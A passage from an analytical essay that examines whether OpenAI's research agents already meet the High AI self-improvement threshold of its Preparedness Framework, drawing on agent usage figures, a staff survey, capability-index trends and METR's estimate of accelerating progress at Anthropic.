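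OpenAI does not seem to have explained how the intern claim fits with its ratings. Its September announcement mentions the Preparedness Framework only when discussing Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI describes the intern as a system, while the High rating applies to a model, but this difference does not do much to reconcile the two. An agent's tools may add a lot to what it can do, but OpenAI's self-improvement tests also give models tools.

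The simplest explanation is that an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. The low success rates for building environments and inference code support this, as do a survey and interviews in which OpenAI's researchers said AI was worse than they were at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code and data. Most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people, although one pre-training researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

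However, OpenAI's definition of an intern sets a high bar. Many human interns could not complete a task that takes a skilled researcher several days, and few could save two researchers two weeks each. An intern by OpenAI's definition may be closer to a mid-career engineer than the word suggests.

Another possible explanation is that a model that helps under supervision is not equivalent to an engineer. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. But human assistants also work under supervision, and the High threshold does not require independence. As with the internal pull requests, what matters is how much of the time saved people then spend checking the work. OpenAI reports how often people intervene but not how long they spend doing so.

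It is also possible that OpenAI's models already have the effect on research that defines High, even without all of an engineer's skills. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier. At that rate, an average agent-workday would need to be worth only

1 / 5.7 ≈ 0.18

of a good engineer's day to provide the equivalent of one assistant per researcher. That seems achievable, though nobody has published an estimate of the true value.

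The closest OpenAI has come to measuring it is a survey of 101 research staff. Asked how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, each person with agents does the work of

10 / 6 ≈ 1.67

people, so the agents add about two-thirds of a colleague per researcher. One full colleague each would correspond to an answer of 50%. By this rough measure, OpenAI was fairly close to High in the autumn of 2026 and may have been past it for some teams.

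The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The 40% figure may be too high because colleagues can postpone some of their work for three months, so losing them briefly does less harm than losing them for good. But respondents may have imagined going back to slightly older agents rather than the tools of 2024, in which case the answer understates the benefit relative to the framework's baseline. A mid-career engineer may also contribute more or less than the average team member.

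The definition covers every researcher, but use of the agents is also uneven. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computing a day, while the top 10% of users used $23,000 or more.

OpenAI's models also have not been improving much faster. On an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. Greater spending on computing could explain some of the roughly 17% difference. But the modest increase does not rule out High, because even an excellent assistant for every researcher might not speed up progress much if experiments have to wait for computing power.

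METR has found a larger effect at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objections that Anthropic removed important evidence from the public version and that its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. The finding is little direct evidence about OpenAI's models, but it makes a large effect from agents more plausible even while people still direct the work.

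The weakness of agents at building complex systems supports OpenAI's rating better than the other explanations do. Supervision supports it less, unless it uses up most of the time saved. The survey gives OpenAI a good reason to examine the question again, and a small change to the wording would make the next survey much more informative. It could ask researchers whether they would rather keep their agents for three months or go back to their 2024 tools and have a good mid-career engineer as an assistant.
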